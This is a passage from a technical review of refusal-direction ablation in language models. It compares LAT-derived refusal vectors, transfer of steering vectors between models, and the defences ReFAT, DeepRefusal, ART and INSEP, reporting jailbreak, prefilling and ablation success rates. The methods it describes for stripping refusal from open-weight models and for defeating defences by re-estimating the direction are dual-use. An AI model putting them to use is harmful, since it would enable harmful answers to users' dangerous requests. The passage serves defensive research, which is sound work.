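Abbas and colleagues found that removing the LAT model's refusal vector from their three Llama 2 models lowered each model's refusal rate by roughly 9 to 10 percentage points more than removing the baseline's vector did. They think that perturbations during training gave the LAT model a more comprehensive representation of refusal, but they did not test this against other explanations.

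The embedding AT and LAT models are both Llama-2-7B-chat with an adapter added, so this result doesn't show that a LAT vector would work well on a Llama model of another size or on a model from another developer.

Shared weights almost certainly explain why the vectors transfer at all, but they don't explain why the LAT vector is stronger than the baseline's. It could be stronger because it captures refusal more accurately or because it disrupts the models more, and the published results can't distinguish between these explanations. It may also be stronger because adversarial training favours features that many models share. Research on image classification gives this idea some support, but the analogy with refusal vectors is loose.

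### Sampling error

Researchers compute a refusal vector from a limited sample of prompts, so it differs somewhat from the vector they would get from an unlimited supply. Let Δ be the difference in means for an unlimited supply, with length D. Suppose the activations in each group lie at an average squared distance of s² from the group's mean, and the sample has n prompts per group. The error in each sample mean then has an average squared length of s²/n. The two errors are independent, so the estimated vector is

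r = Δ + e, where ‖e‖² is 2s²/n on average

If the activations spread over many directions, e is almost perpendicular to Δ, and the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true vector is about

cos θ ≈ D / √(D² + 2s²/n) = 1 / √(1 + 2s²/(nD²))

The estimate improves when the groups are further apart, when each group is tighter, and when there are more prompts. In the earlier example, the difference in means had a squared length of 100 and each group had an average squared spread of 50. With 10 prompts per group, the cosine is 10/√110, or 0.95. With 100 prompts per group, it is 10/√101, or 0.995.

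Ablating an inaccurate refusal vector removes less of the true refusal direction. If an activation of size c lies entirely along the true direction, ablation leaves c(1 − cos²θ) along that direction, where θ is the angle between the estimated and true vectors. This is about 9% of c when the vector is estimated from 10 prompts per group, and about 1% with 100.

For Llama 2, the SVD shares give a rough estimate of the cosine between the measured and true differences in means. If the difference vectors were uncentred and the first component lies close to the difference in means, its share of the squared length is about D²/(D² + 2s²), where D is the distance between the group means and s² is the total variance within each group. The baseline's share of 49.43% gives 2s²/D² = 1.02, so the cosine with 100 prompts per group would be 0.995. It would be 0.994 for embedding AT and 0.996 for LAT. Ablation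 would leave 1.0% of the component in the baseline, 1.3% in the embedding AT model and 0.8% in the LAT model. Even if the difference in means accounted for only a quarter of the squared length, the cosine would be 0.985.

Differences this small are unlikely to produce a gap of 9 or 10 points in refusal. The early write-up of the experiments also reports that ablation results converged once the vectors used about 100 examples, which makes sampling error a less likely explanation. Splitting the 100 pairs in half and computing a vector from each half would test this directly. For the baseline, the formula predicts a cosine of about 0.98 between the two vectors. A much lower value would mean that sampling error matters more than these figures suggest.

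### Differences in topic

More prompts don't help if the two collections differ in some consistent way besides harmfulness. If requests for code are more common in AdvBench than in Alpaca, for example, the difference in means will contain a component for code however many prompts go into it. Write t for the direction that the later layers use to decide on refusal and c for a perpendicular direction that reflects topic and format, both of length one. Then

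Δ = at + bc, and cos θ = a / √(a² + b²)

With a = 8 and b = 6, the cosine is 0.8, and ablating Δ leaves 36% of the component along t. If LAT raises a to 12 and leaves b at 6, the cosine rises to 0.89, and ablation leaves 20%. The LAT vector would then also work better in the baseline model, if t is the same in both models.

A vector's length has no effect on ablation, so a larger gap between harmful and harmless prompts makes the vector more effective only if its refusal component grows relative to the rest of the vector. The linear model of latent perturbations predicts this growth only when the readout is fixed.

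The LAT vector may work better because it captures the refusal direction more accurately. This is plausible because the embedding AT vector was weak even in its own model, which shows that a model's difference in means can be a poor estimate of the direction that matters. The LAT vector might also be "comprehensive" in a different sense, combining several kinds of refusal that the baseline's vector only partly covers. In Gemma 2 9B, mixing 11 kinds of refusal gave a much stronger direction than any single kind did. Comparing refusal rates by type of harmful request would help to distinguish the two explanations, because a broader vector should improve most on the types that the baseline's vector handles badly.

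It would be a mistake to judge a vector's accuracy by how well it separates harmful from harmless prompts. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions for detecting a concept with directions for changing a model's behaviour. They used three instruction-tuned models from different families and adjusted the difference in means for Σ, the covariance of the activations within each group:

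w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

A small λ turns the vector away from directions in which members of the same group vary widely, while a very large λ leaves the difference in means unchanged.

For truthfulness and sentiment, the best detectors used a moderate λ. They scored a random example with the concept above one without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference in means. But when Sadeghi and Becker added the directions to the models' activations, the best detector of truthfulness had 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference in means when both disrupted unrelated text equally. They didn't study refusal, and they added directions instead of ablating them. Still, if refusal behaves similarly, the LAT vector could be better at suppressing refusal without being better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

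Sadeghi and Becker's sentiment results are also relevant to the effect of topic. A partly adjusted direction changed the models' behaviour 27% to 56% more than the difference in means did. When they matched the texts used to compute the direction with those used to test it, this gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. The adjustment seems to have helped mostly by correcting for a mismatch between the two sets of texts.

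The clearest way to test whether topic explains the LAT vector's advantage on Llama 2 would be to recompute the baseline vector from prompts matched by subject. If topic is the reason, the new baseline vector should be closer to the LAT vector and suppress refusal about as well. If it suppresses refusal no better than the old baseline vector, topic is probably not the reason.

### Shared coordinates

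A refusal vector is a list of 4,096 numbers that have meaning only in a particular coordinate system. In the two-dimensional example, the refusal direction was (0.6, 0.8). Suppose someone rotated every vector in the network by 90 degrees and adjusted the weights to compensate. The network would produce the same text, but its refusal direction would now be (−0.8, 0.6). Ablating (0.6, 0.8) in the rotated network would leave the refusal component unchanged.

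Two models trained separately from random starting weights won't necessarily use the same coordinates, even if they represent the same things, so one model's refusal vector could be nearly perpendicular to the other's. The three Llama 2 variants, however, started from the same weights, and most of the computation that writes to and reads from the residual stream is the same in all of them. It therefore isn't surprising that the baseline's vector suppressed refusal in all three.

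Shared coordinates make transfer possible, but they don't explain why the LAT vector works better in the baseline model than the baseline's own vector. If they were the only factor, we would expect a vector from a related model to work about as well as the model's own vector, or slightly worse.

The cosine similarities between the three vectors would be informative and are easy to compute, but Abbas and colleagues don't report them. Suppose the LAT and baseline vectors had a cosine of 0.8. With both scaled to length one, the LAT vector could be written as

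r̂_LAT = 0.8 r̂_base + 0.6 u

where u has length one and is perpendicular to the baseline vector. Ablating u in the baseline model, alone and together with the baseline vector, would show whether the new part affects refusal. A cosine above 0.99 would be puzzling, because nearly identical vectors should have nearly identical effects. The missing swaps with the embedding AT vector would help too, by showing whether that vector is weak in every model.

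### Transfer between separately trained models

Refusal vectors can work in separately trained models, but researchers usually have to translate them first. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's by running both on 12,800 neutral texts. If the map from model A to model B has matrix M, a refusal vector δ from A becomes Mδ in B. The map's constant term cancels because δ is a difference between two activations.

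Researchers moved directions for truthfulness and sentiment between every pair of three models, each way, for 12 tests. The translated difference-in-means directions had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own. Some of the loss may come from the maps, which predicted activations less accurately on the truthfulness and sentiment texts than on neutral text. Directions used for detection kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. This suggests that the models are more alike in how they represent a concept than in how that representation affects their output, but nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria set before the experiment.

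In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) also provide direct evidence for refusal. They used seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which gave 42 ordered pairs. For each pair, they trained a small network to predict one model's activations from the other's. To use model B's refusal vector in model A, they translated A's activations into B's space, applied the vector there, and translated the resulting change back.

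On three sets of harmful requests, learned maps transferred the suppression of refusal much better than simpler maps did, on average across model pairs. An intervention computed directly on the target model served as the upper bound for transfer. The quality of the map limits the result, so a failed transfer doesn't prove that two models represent refusal differently.

Matching layers between models was part of the difficulty. The learned maps predicted each layer of one model from several neighbouring layers of the other, and they predicted less accurately when restricted to a single source layer. Maps involving Gemma were less accurate than the others. In the Llama 2 study, layer 14 is the same layer in all three models, so the layers don't need to be matched.

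Steering vectors seem to transfer more easily between models in the same family. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) reports that refusal-removing vectors translated between the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, in either direction, had the same effect as the target model's own. It used 15 samples at each steering strength, so a difference of 10 points would have been hard to see. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) cites earlier work by Cao and colleagues that also found transfer within a family, especially for concepts such as power-seeking. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved steering vectors between models with embeddings of different sizes, and in most cases they had effects similar to those of the target model's own vectors.

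A refusal vector taken from another model usually works about as well as the model's own vector or somewhat worse, but the LAT vector works better. If the baseline model refused every request before ablation, its own vector removed 79.6 percentage points of refusal and the LAT vector removed 89.2, or 112% as much. Sadeghi and Becker's translated vectors never exceeded 93%, though adding a vector and ablating one are different interventions.

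Researchers could use the same maps to test whether a LAT vector has captured something common to many models. They could translate both the LAT vector and the baseline vector from Llama 2 into a model from another family, using one map for both. An inaccurate map would weaken both vectors, though not necessarily by the same amount. If the LAT vector still suppressed refusal more than the baseline across several target models, its advantage would extend beyond Llama 2's weights. Training LAT adapters on a second family would separately test whether LAT reliably produces stronger vectors.

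### Robust features in image classifiers

The idea that adversarial training brings out widely shared features comes from image classification. An attacker can alter an image so that one network misclassifies it, then try the altered image on a second network. Fooling the second network is much harder when the attacker wants a specific wrong answer, such as "teapot" for a picture of a dog. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, found that these targeted attacks transfer much better when the first network has had a little adversarial training.

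They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class, and assigned each a random wrong class as its target. They then optimised small changes to each photograph against a source network, ResNet50. Each version of the source was trained to withstand perturbations up to a different maximum length ε, with ε = 0 for ordinary training. The table shows how often other networks then gave the target class. VGG16, Xception and DenseNet121 are convolutional networks, like the source. ViT is a transformer, as is the version of CLIP they tested, which was trained to match images with captions.

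| Network under attack | Source with ε = 0 | Source with ε = 0.1 | Source with ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

To find out why, Springer and colleagues altered one image until the source network's internal representation of it resembled that of a second image. They then measured the cosine similarity between another network's representations of the two images. For VGG16, the average similarity was 0.333 with an ordinary source, 0.528 at ε = 0.1, and 0.333 at ε = 5. They concluded that slightly robust networks rely on features that overlap with those of every network they tested, while highly robust ones don't use many of the features that ordinary networks use. All their source networks had the same architecture, so the best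 value of ε may differ for other architectures.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) challenged this explanation in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*. They also found that a small training budget improved transfer and a large one harmed it, but the gradients that attackers follow became less similar between the source and target networks as the budget grew. They attributed the initial improvement to smoothness, meaning that the source network's gradient changes less from one point to the next. Smoothness rose quickly at small budgets and then levelled off, while similarity kept falling.

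If smoothness is what helps attacks transfer, the source model shouldn't need training on adversarial examples, and often it didn't. Zhang and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on a ResNet50 using CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and the smallest of three attack budgets. The attacks succeeded 54.3% of the time when crafted on an ordinary model, 59.0% when crafted on an adversarially trained one, and 76.1% when crafted on one trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose close neighbours also perform well. On a second dataset, adversarial training beat this method against some networks. The paper also cites a large study of commercial image services that found no strong correlation between adversarial training and transfer.

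The two studies measured different kinds of similarity, so they don't flatly contradict each other. Gradients at the input can point in different directions while the finished perturbations still affect similar features. But the image results no longer clearly support the claim that adversarial training makes networks rely on shared features.

Applying explanations of image-attack transfer to refusal vectors requires further assumptions. An image attack changes pixels, which every network takes as input, whereas a refusal vector changes hidden states, whose coordinates differ between separately trained models. The image attack is also found by taking many gradient steps against the source network, so a smoother source can make the search work better. A difference in means is computed by averaging recorded activations, without a search, so smoothness would have to affect it in some other way.

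The comparison between the two adversarially trained Llama models also fits the analogy poorly. The embedding AT vector was the weakest in the only model where Abbas and colleagues tried it. By analogy, it might be expected to transfer at least as well as the LAT vector, because embedding AT perturbs the input and so is closer to adversarial training on images. This evidence isn't decisive, since embedding AT may have used too large a training budget, which the image results allow for, and the vector's effect on the other two models is unknown.

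The image studies suggest training several LAT models with different perturbation budgets and testing each one's refusal vector on the baseline. If the analogy holds, the vectors should work better as the budget increases, then worse. A similar improvement in vectors from adapters trained with random perturbations of the same size would mean that the adversary wasn't responsible.

### Damage beyond refusal

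The LAT vector's advantage could also come from incoherent responses, which aren't counted as refusals. Out of 520 requests, its advantage is 50 fewer refusals in the baseline model, 54 in the embedding AT model and 46 in the LAT model. If the LAT vector made about 50 more responses incoherent in each model, that could account for the whole advantage.

The LAT model gave invalid responses after ablation at layers 2 and 3, which is some reason to suspect damage. But those vectors came from other layers, and the model rather than the vectors may have been the cause. At layer 14, the LAT vector lowered refusal by about the same amount in the baseline model, whose weights LAT never changed, so any damage there would have to come from the vector itself. Abbas and colleagues would probably have noticed if most responses had been nonsense, but they don't report how many were.

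The LAT vector could be more disruptive if it overlaps with a direction that the model uses for ordinary text. Ablation would then remove information needed for grammar or subject matter along with the refusal signal. Sadeghi and Becker measure this kind of side effect by comparing a model's next-token probabilities before and after an intervention on neutral sentences:

K = average over sentences x of KL( p_before(· | x) ‖ p_after(· | x) )

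The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Comparing two vectors at the same K prevents one from looking stronger merely because it changes the model more.

Their experiments also show that disruption alone can change behaviour. In one, they pushed models towards saying "I don't know" on factual questions. On questions a model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, the difference in means raised the rate of such replies by 44, 30 and 18 points in the three models, while a random direction with the same K raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Answers a model was already unsure about could therefore change under almost any disturbance. Some refusals that survive ablation of the baseline vector may be similarly fragile.

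For Llama 2, the most useful measurement would be to label every response as a refusal, a coherent answer or nonsense, and to repeat the test with random directions. Partial ablation would allow a comparison at equal K:

x′ = x − αr̂r̂ᵀx, with α between 0 and 1

Researchers could lower α for the more disruptive vector until both vectors had the same effect on neutral text. If the LAT vector still led to coherent answers on more harmful requests than the baseline vector did, it would be the better estimate of the refusal direction. Otherwise, its advantage would come mostly from disruption. Researchers would still need the labels, because equal disruption on neutral text doesn't guarantee equal disruption on harmful requests.

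## Training that uses the refusal direction itself as the perturbation

LAT searches for a new perturbation in every batch, which takes many passes through the model. If refusal depends mainly on one direction, a training method could skip the search and remove that direction instead. Three methods from 2024 to 2026 do this.

In the linear model with a fixed readout, enlarging the signal along the readout is enough to withstand LAT. Ablation along the readout sets that signal to zero however large it is, so the model has to use other information to refuse. Methods that remove the refusal direction therefore test more directly than LAT whether a model can refuse without it.

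### Jailbreaks and the refusal feature

Yu and colleagues based refusal feature adversarial training, or ReFAT, on a claim about how jailbreaks work. ("Refusal feature" is their name for the difference in means at each layer.) They attacked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with 400 HarmBench requests, using four very different methods: GCG's optimised suffixes, PAIR's automated rewriting, a genetic algorithm called AutoDAN, and templates written by people. For each attack, they kept the jailbreaks that succeeded and computed the average change in activation:

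s = (mean activation on successful jailbreaks) − (mean activation on the same requests without the jailbreak)

If jailbreaks suppress the refusal feature, s should point against the refusal vector. It did for all four attacks, with cosine similarities well above those of a control vector computed from a random split of the prompts. However, this could be a by-product of the jailbreaks' success. If the refusal vector partly reflects whether the model is going to refuse, any successful jailbreak will lower the component along it, however the jailbreak works.

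Yu and colleagues therefore reran the successful jailbreaks while holding the component along the refusal vector at its average for plain harmful requests. All four attacks became much less successful. MMLU scores fell by less than a point, so a general loss of ability in the models doesn't explain why the attacks worked less often.

This result rules out the explanation that the jailbreaks left the component at its usual level and interfered with a later step, because resetting the component would then have changed nothing. But it doesn't show that the jailbreaks worked only by lowering the component. Arditi and colleagues found that adding the refusal vector makes models refuse even harmless requests, so a high component may force a refusal regardless of what else a jailbreak changes.

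### Whether ablation is the worst perturbation

Yu and colleagues also argue that ablation approximates the worst-case perturbation of the hidden states, which LAT looks for by gradient search. Let H be the hidden states on a harmful request, y_r a refusal and y_c a compliant answer. A natural safety score under a perturbation δ is the log-likelihood ratio

z(δ) = log p(y_r | H + δ) − log p(y_c | H + δ)

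and the worst-case perturbation of a given length is the one with the lowest z. (The paper prints the quotient of the two logarithms. Read literally, its formulas would reward a vector for increasing refusal, so they probably contain sign errors.)

For each request that a model normally refused, the researchers ranked the refusal vector and 99 random vectors of the same length by their effect on the score. Refusal vectors from the last few layers ranked close to the worst case.

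Random vectors are a very weak baseline, though. In 4,096 dimensions, even the best of 99 random unit vectors has a component of only about 0.04 along the worst-case direction. A refusal vector with a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to that direction would almost always have a larger effect than all 99, but to a first approximation only a tenth of the worst-case effect. A proper test would compare the refusal vector with the perturbation that LAT finds at the same length. ReFAT can still be useful if the claim is false, because a training perturbation doesn't have to be the worst possible one.

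### How ReFAT trains a model

Every four training steps, ReFAT runs the current model on 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests and recomputes the refusal direction at each layer as the difference between the mean activations for the two sets. It does this because training changes the activations. In about half of the batches, ReFAT removes each layer's direction from the hidden states of the harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them anyway. It does this in the last three quarters of the layers (layers 8 to 32 for Llama 3 and Mistral). In the other batches, it trains the model to refuse harmful requests without removing anything. It also trains the model to answer harmless requests, whose hidden states it never changes. ReFAT removes the direction only during training, not when the finished model is used.

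A ReFAT step takes 1.5 forward passes and 1 backward pass on average. A LAT or CAT step takes 11 of each, about nine times as many passes in total.

ReFAT ablates only the harmful requests, so a model could learn a shortcut, refusing whenever the component along the refusal direction is unusually low, without finding any other sign of harm. In the two-dimensional example, ablated harmful requests have a component of 0, while harmless requests keep their average of 2. Yu and colleagues trained without the correction for the harmless average because it slowed training and helped little. They included it in their tests, where it should have made this shortcut fail, so the shortcut can't explain all of ReFAT's robustness.

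The table gives the main results, which use the same requests and judges that Yu and colleagues used to test CAT and LAT. The three attack columns show the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully, and the last column shows how often each model answered harmless XSTest requests.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Refusal vector removed | MMLU | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
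| Llama 3 8B, original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 65.9% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 63.8% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 65.2% | 97.6% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 63.5% | 69.7% | 85.6% | 58.9% | 92.4% |
| Mistral 7B, ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 21.1% | 58.2% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 7B, original | 61.4% | 38.4% | 92.8% | 52.0% | 89.2% |
| Gemma 7B, ReFAT | 11.6% | 8.8% | 18.8% | 52.4% | 88.7% |

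ReFAT and LAT performed comparably against ordinary jailbreaks, and LAT did better against GCG. Removing the refusal vector produced a clear difference between them. In Llama 3, removing the vector raised the ReFAT model's rate of harmful answers by only 2.8 points, from 7.6% without an attack. The increase was larger in Mistral (15.3 points) and Gemma (13.6 points).

ReFAT reduced ordinary performance only slightly on these models, which all date from 2023 or 2024. XSTest may understate over-refusal, because the training data included 150 other XSTest examples. But on 5,700 MMLU questions, which no model should refuse, the three ReFAT models refused 0, 2 and 6, compared with 0, 11 and 15 for CAT.

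Some GCG prompts still succeeded against the Llama 3 model, often by getting it to reply in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the refusal vectors from more varied languages and styles.

### DeepRefusal

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, introduced DeepRefusal, which removes the direction at random places in the network. It first computes one refusal vector from the original model, using Arditi and colleagues' selection procedure, and keeps it fixed throughout training. At layer l and token position t, the activation becomes

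x′ = x − QₗMₗₜ r̂r̂ᵀx

where Qₗ and Mₗₜ are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Ablation happens only where both equal 1, which is a share p² of all positions. At the recommended p = 0.5, this means an average of 8 of Llama's 32 layers for each token. DeepRefusal applies the same procedure separately to the outputs of the attention blocks and MLPs.

DeepRefusal also trains the model to recover from prefilling. In some training examples, the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer come before the refusal, so the model has to stop partway and decline. Unlike ReFAT, DeepRefusal also ablates the refusal direction on harmless requests, so the model can't treat ablation as a sign that a request is harmful.

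Xie and colleagues tested each trained model with two refusal vectors, one computed from the trained model and one from the same model before training. The second test measures transfer between closely related models, not between model families. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded. "Refusal training" used the same requests without ablation or harmful prefixes. CircuitBreaker trains a model to move the hidden states that precede harmful output away from their usual values.

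| Model | Vector from original model removed | Own vector removed | Prefilled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 92.5% | 92.5% | 86.8% |
| Refusal training | 70.8% | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| CircuitBreaker | 48.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| LAT | 87.5% | 91.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepRefusal | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, original | 90.4% | 90.4% | 30.1% |
| Refusal training | 20.7% | 73.3% | 64.5% |
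| CircuitBreaker | 7.9% | 66.0% | 5.4% |
| CAT | 0.6% | not given | 0.2% |
| DeepRefusal | 0.0% | 36.9% | 0.0% |

DeepRefusal was the only method that resisted both vectors in Llama 3. It also resisted both in Gemma 7B, where at most 1.3% of requests succeeded. LAT stopped every prefilled answer but gave almost no protection against ablation. The LAT model's own vector was slightly stronger than the original model's, as in Abbas and colleagues' Llama 2 experiment, but the 3.5-point gap is within sampling error for about 500 requests.

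Testing with a single vector can be misleading. After Llama 2 received ordinary refusal training, removing the original model's vector succeeded only 20.7% of the time, but removing the trained model's own vector succeeded 73.3% of the time. Fine-tuning alone had made the old vector a poor one to test with, so CAT's 0.6% success rate is hard to interpret without a result for its own vector. CAT's result also contrasts with that of Abbas and colleagues' embedding AT model, which refused only 24% of requests after the baseline vector was removed. CAT used a targeted adversary, unlike theirs, and also trained on refusals of harmful requests.

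DeepRefusal had little effect on MMLU scores, but it lowered Llama 3's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers, from 6.89 to 5.94. The Llama 3 model also refused 29.0% of harmless requests chosen to look risky, about the same as LAT's 28.5%. One attack the training wasn't designed for, which disguises requests as code, succeeded 73.5% of the time against the Mistral version.

### Abliteration-resistant tuning

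Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, proposed abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. It edits the weights during training instead of the activations. At regular intervals, it computes a refusal vector at every layer, tries removing each one at its own layer, and picks the layer where removal makes harmful answers most likely. It then trains against removal at that layer with the loss

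L = −log( CE(harmful answer) )

where CE is the cross-entropy of the harmful answer under the edited model, which is high when the answer is unlikely. Minimising L makes the harmful answer less likely. The logarithm weakens the push as CE grows, so training doesn't keep lowering the probability of an answer that is already very unlikely. ART applies the resulting update to the unedited weights, and a second term trains the unedited model on acceptable responses.

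ReFAT and DeepRefusal train the ablated model to produce a refusal, whereas ART's main loss only discourages harmful answers. An evasive or confused reply would also satisfy that loss, so a drop in harmful answers after ART doesn't necessarily mean that the ablated model still refuses.

On Gemma 3 1B, ART reduced the success rate of ablation from 93% to 49%. Kuo and colleagues also added ART to two defences against harmful fine-tuning. With TAR, which trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks, the rate fell from 76% to 55%. With SEAM, which makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities, it fell from 80% to 64%. On Llama 3.1 8B, ART alone lowered the rate by 34 points. The Gemma model's refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 11%.

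Kuo and colleagues measured these rates with a demanding test. They tried removing the refusal direction at each layer and at several strengths, and counted a request as successful if any attempt produced a harmful answer. The rates therefore can't be compared directly with those for ReFAT or DeepRefusal. The study also didn't include a model trained for the same number of steps without ablation, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the simulated removal.

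### When the direction is estimated again

Training against one estimate of the refusal direction might only teach a model to refuse along another. Brugere and colleagues raise this objection to all three methods. Anyone who has the weights can compute a new vector from the trained model, using different prompts or a different layer or token position. (They also propose a competing defence, INSEP, which tries to remove the signal that such estimates rely on.)

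Kuo and colleagues repeated the whole extraction on each trained model, so their results already include a new estimate. Yu and colleagues recomputed the vectors during training, but they don't specify whether their final test used vectors from the trained model. The clearest evidence comes from Xie and colleagues, who varied p in Llama 3:

| p | Share of positions ablated in training | Success, original model's vector | Success, own vector | Harmless requests refused |
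|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

As the objection predicts, the model trained with p = 0.3 largely resists the vector used in training, but a vector computed from the trained model works almost as well as if training had included no ablation. At p = 0.5 this weakness nearly disappears, so stronger training can overcome it in Llama 3. Stronger training also makes the model refuse more harmless requests, almost half of them at p = 1. The p = 0 model was trained with the same data and harmful prefixes but no ablation, so comparing it with the other models shows that the ablation itself provided the resistance.

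This answer doesn't hold for Llama 2. DeepRefusal at p = 0.5 blocked every attack that used the original model's refusal vector, but attacks that used the trained model's own vector succeeded 36.9% of the time.

Xie and colleagues also attacked Llama 3 with three vectors built in other ways. Two came from Wollschläger and colleagues' methods for finding perpendicular and representationally independent refusal directions, and the third came from a linear classifier trained to separate harmful from harmless activations. Attacks with these vectors succeeded between 46.8% and 90.6% of the time against the original model, and at most 1.3% of the time against DeepRefusal. The paper does not specify whether the first two vectors came from the original or the trained model, which matters for the objection.

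Xie and colleagues found that recomputing the vector during training, as ReFAT does, protected less well against new estimates than keeping it fixed. A version of DeepRefusal that recomputed its vectors this way still gave harmful answers to 75.8% of requests after its own vector was removed. They report that the recomputed vectors were unstable and often failed to control refusal. Prefilled answers succeeded against this version 76.2% of the time, close to the 83.7% for a version without the harmful prefixes, so it may have differed in other ways as well.

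The lack of selection seems to be a bigger problem than the small samples. If Llama 3's activations vary about as much as Llama 2's, a vector from 32 prompts per group would have a cosine similarity of about 0.98 to one from unlimited prompts. But ReFAT uses the difference in means at every layer, whereas DeepRefusal chooses the single vector that best controls refusal. In the undefended Llama 3, ReFAT's form of ablation produced harmful answers to 53.3% of requests, and DeepRefusal's to 92.5%. The requests and judges differed, but ReFAT may have been trained and tested against a weaker form of ablation.

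*Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a similar problem with another defence, decoy direction optimisation, which adds a misleading signal to harmful prompts so that extraction finds the decoy instead of the refusal direction. When the direction was re-estimated adaptively, the attack's success rate rose back to 65%. Brugere and colleagues retrained ReFAT and ART on eight models and computed new vectors from the retrained models. ART gave partial protection against these vectors, and ReFAT gave none on average. They didn't test DeepRefusal.

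### What carries refusal afterwards

A model that still refuses after ablation could be using a second direction, copies of the signal at other layers, or something that the difference in means doesn't detect. Researchers should be able to distinguish the first two by changing the vector or the layers they ablate.

If harmful and harmless prompts differ on average along a second direction, a new difference in means will include it. Removing that new vector at the layer it came from makes the two group means identical, as in the two-dimensional example, so a model that relies on this difference should stop refusing. This fits the results for the DeepRefusal model with p = 0.3 and the Llama 2 version, which both resisted removal of the old vector much better than removal of their own. Removing both vectors together would show whether the second direction replaced the first or works alongside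 it.

Copies of the refusal signal at other layers would protect a model against removal at one layer. ART trains and tests with edits to one layer at a time, so it could succeed by encouraging such copies, even if each is easy to remove. Copies would help less under ReFAT, which removes each layer's vector throughout most of the network. Removing every layer's own vector at once from an ART model would test for copies. If refusal collapsed under that test but survived every single-layer edit, the model would probably be relying on copies across layers.

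If refusal survived even that, the model might be using a signal whose average is the same for harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose harmful prompts lie at +3 or −3 along some direction, in equal numbers, and harmless prompts lie near 0. Both groups have a mean of 0, so the difference in means misses the direction, but an MLP can still detect that a component is far from zero. DeepRefusal's success against its own vector in Llama 3 could come from such a signal, or from an ordinary linear signal at a layer or token position that the chosen vector doesn't cover.

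The attack results don't resolve this, and the papers on ReFAT, DeepRefusal and ART don't report stable rank or separability for the trained models. Yu and colleagues' sample answers offer a small clue. With the refusal vector removed, the original Llama 3 begins in a friendly tone and then gives a harmful answer. The ReFAT model also begins playfully, in one case with "The old 'don't do this' alert!", but then declines. The old direction still seems to affect the opening words, while the refusal that follows depends on something else.

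Brugere and colleagues measured the effects of INSEP, which trains a model to keep refusing while harmful and harmless activations overlap along the difference in means. In Llama 3.2 1B, INSEP reduced the squared distance between the group means at layer 8 from 5.06 to 0.05. The difference in means then distinguished harmful from harmless prompts no better than chance, but a direction adjusted for the spread of the activations, like the one Sadeghi and Becker used, still distinguished them almost perfectly.

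Ablating the adjusted direction tested whether refusal had moved to it. In the undefended model, ablating it gave a harmfulness score of 0.395, compared with 0.540 for ablating the difference in means. In the INSEP model, the scores were 0.036 and 0.032 respectively, so refusal did not depend on the most obvious remaining linear difference. The adjusted direction already separated the prompts at the first layer of the untrained model, so it probably reflects what the prompts are about.

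Taking the vector one token earlier raised the INSEP model's harmfulness score from 0.039 to 0.128. That is still well below the undefended model's 0.763, but it shows that testing only the final token misses some of the signal. INSEP trains directly for this kind of overlap, so we can't infer from its results what ReFAT or DeepRefusal does inside a model. The same measurements on a DeepRefusal model could test whether its new refusal vector detects harmfulness without controlling refusal. This would be the case if harmful and harmless prompts still lay far apart along the vector and removing it had no effect.

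## Comparisons across many models and removal methods

Brugere and colleagues retrained eight chat models separately with LAT and six other defences, then attacked each resulting model in five ways. After they removed a single refusal direction, the LAT models' answers were on average nearly as harmful as the undefended models'. LAT made some models harder to attack and others easier, and its largest gain was in a model that the training had broken.

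### How the benchmark scores a model

The eight models have 1 to 14 billion parameters and come from six families. Besides LAT, ReFAT and ART, the defences are representation rerouting, Booster (a defence against harmful fine-tuning), AMRA (which swaps the refusal signal for random substitutes and adjusts later weights to read them), and INSEP (Brugere and colleagues' own method). They trained each defence three times per model with different seeds, but could not run AMRA on Phi-4.

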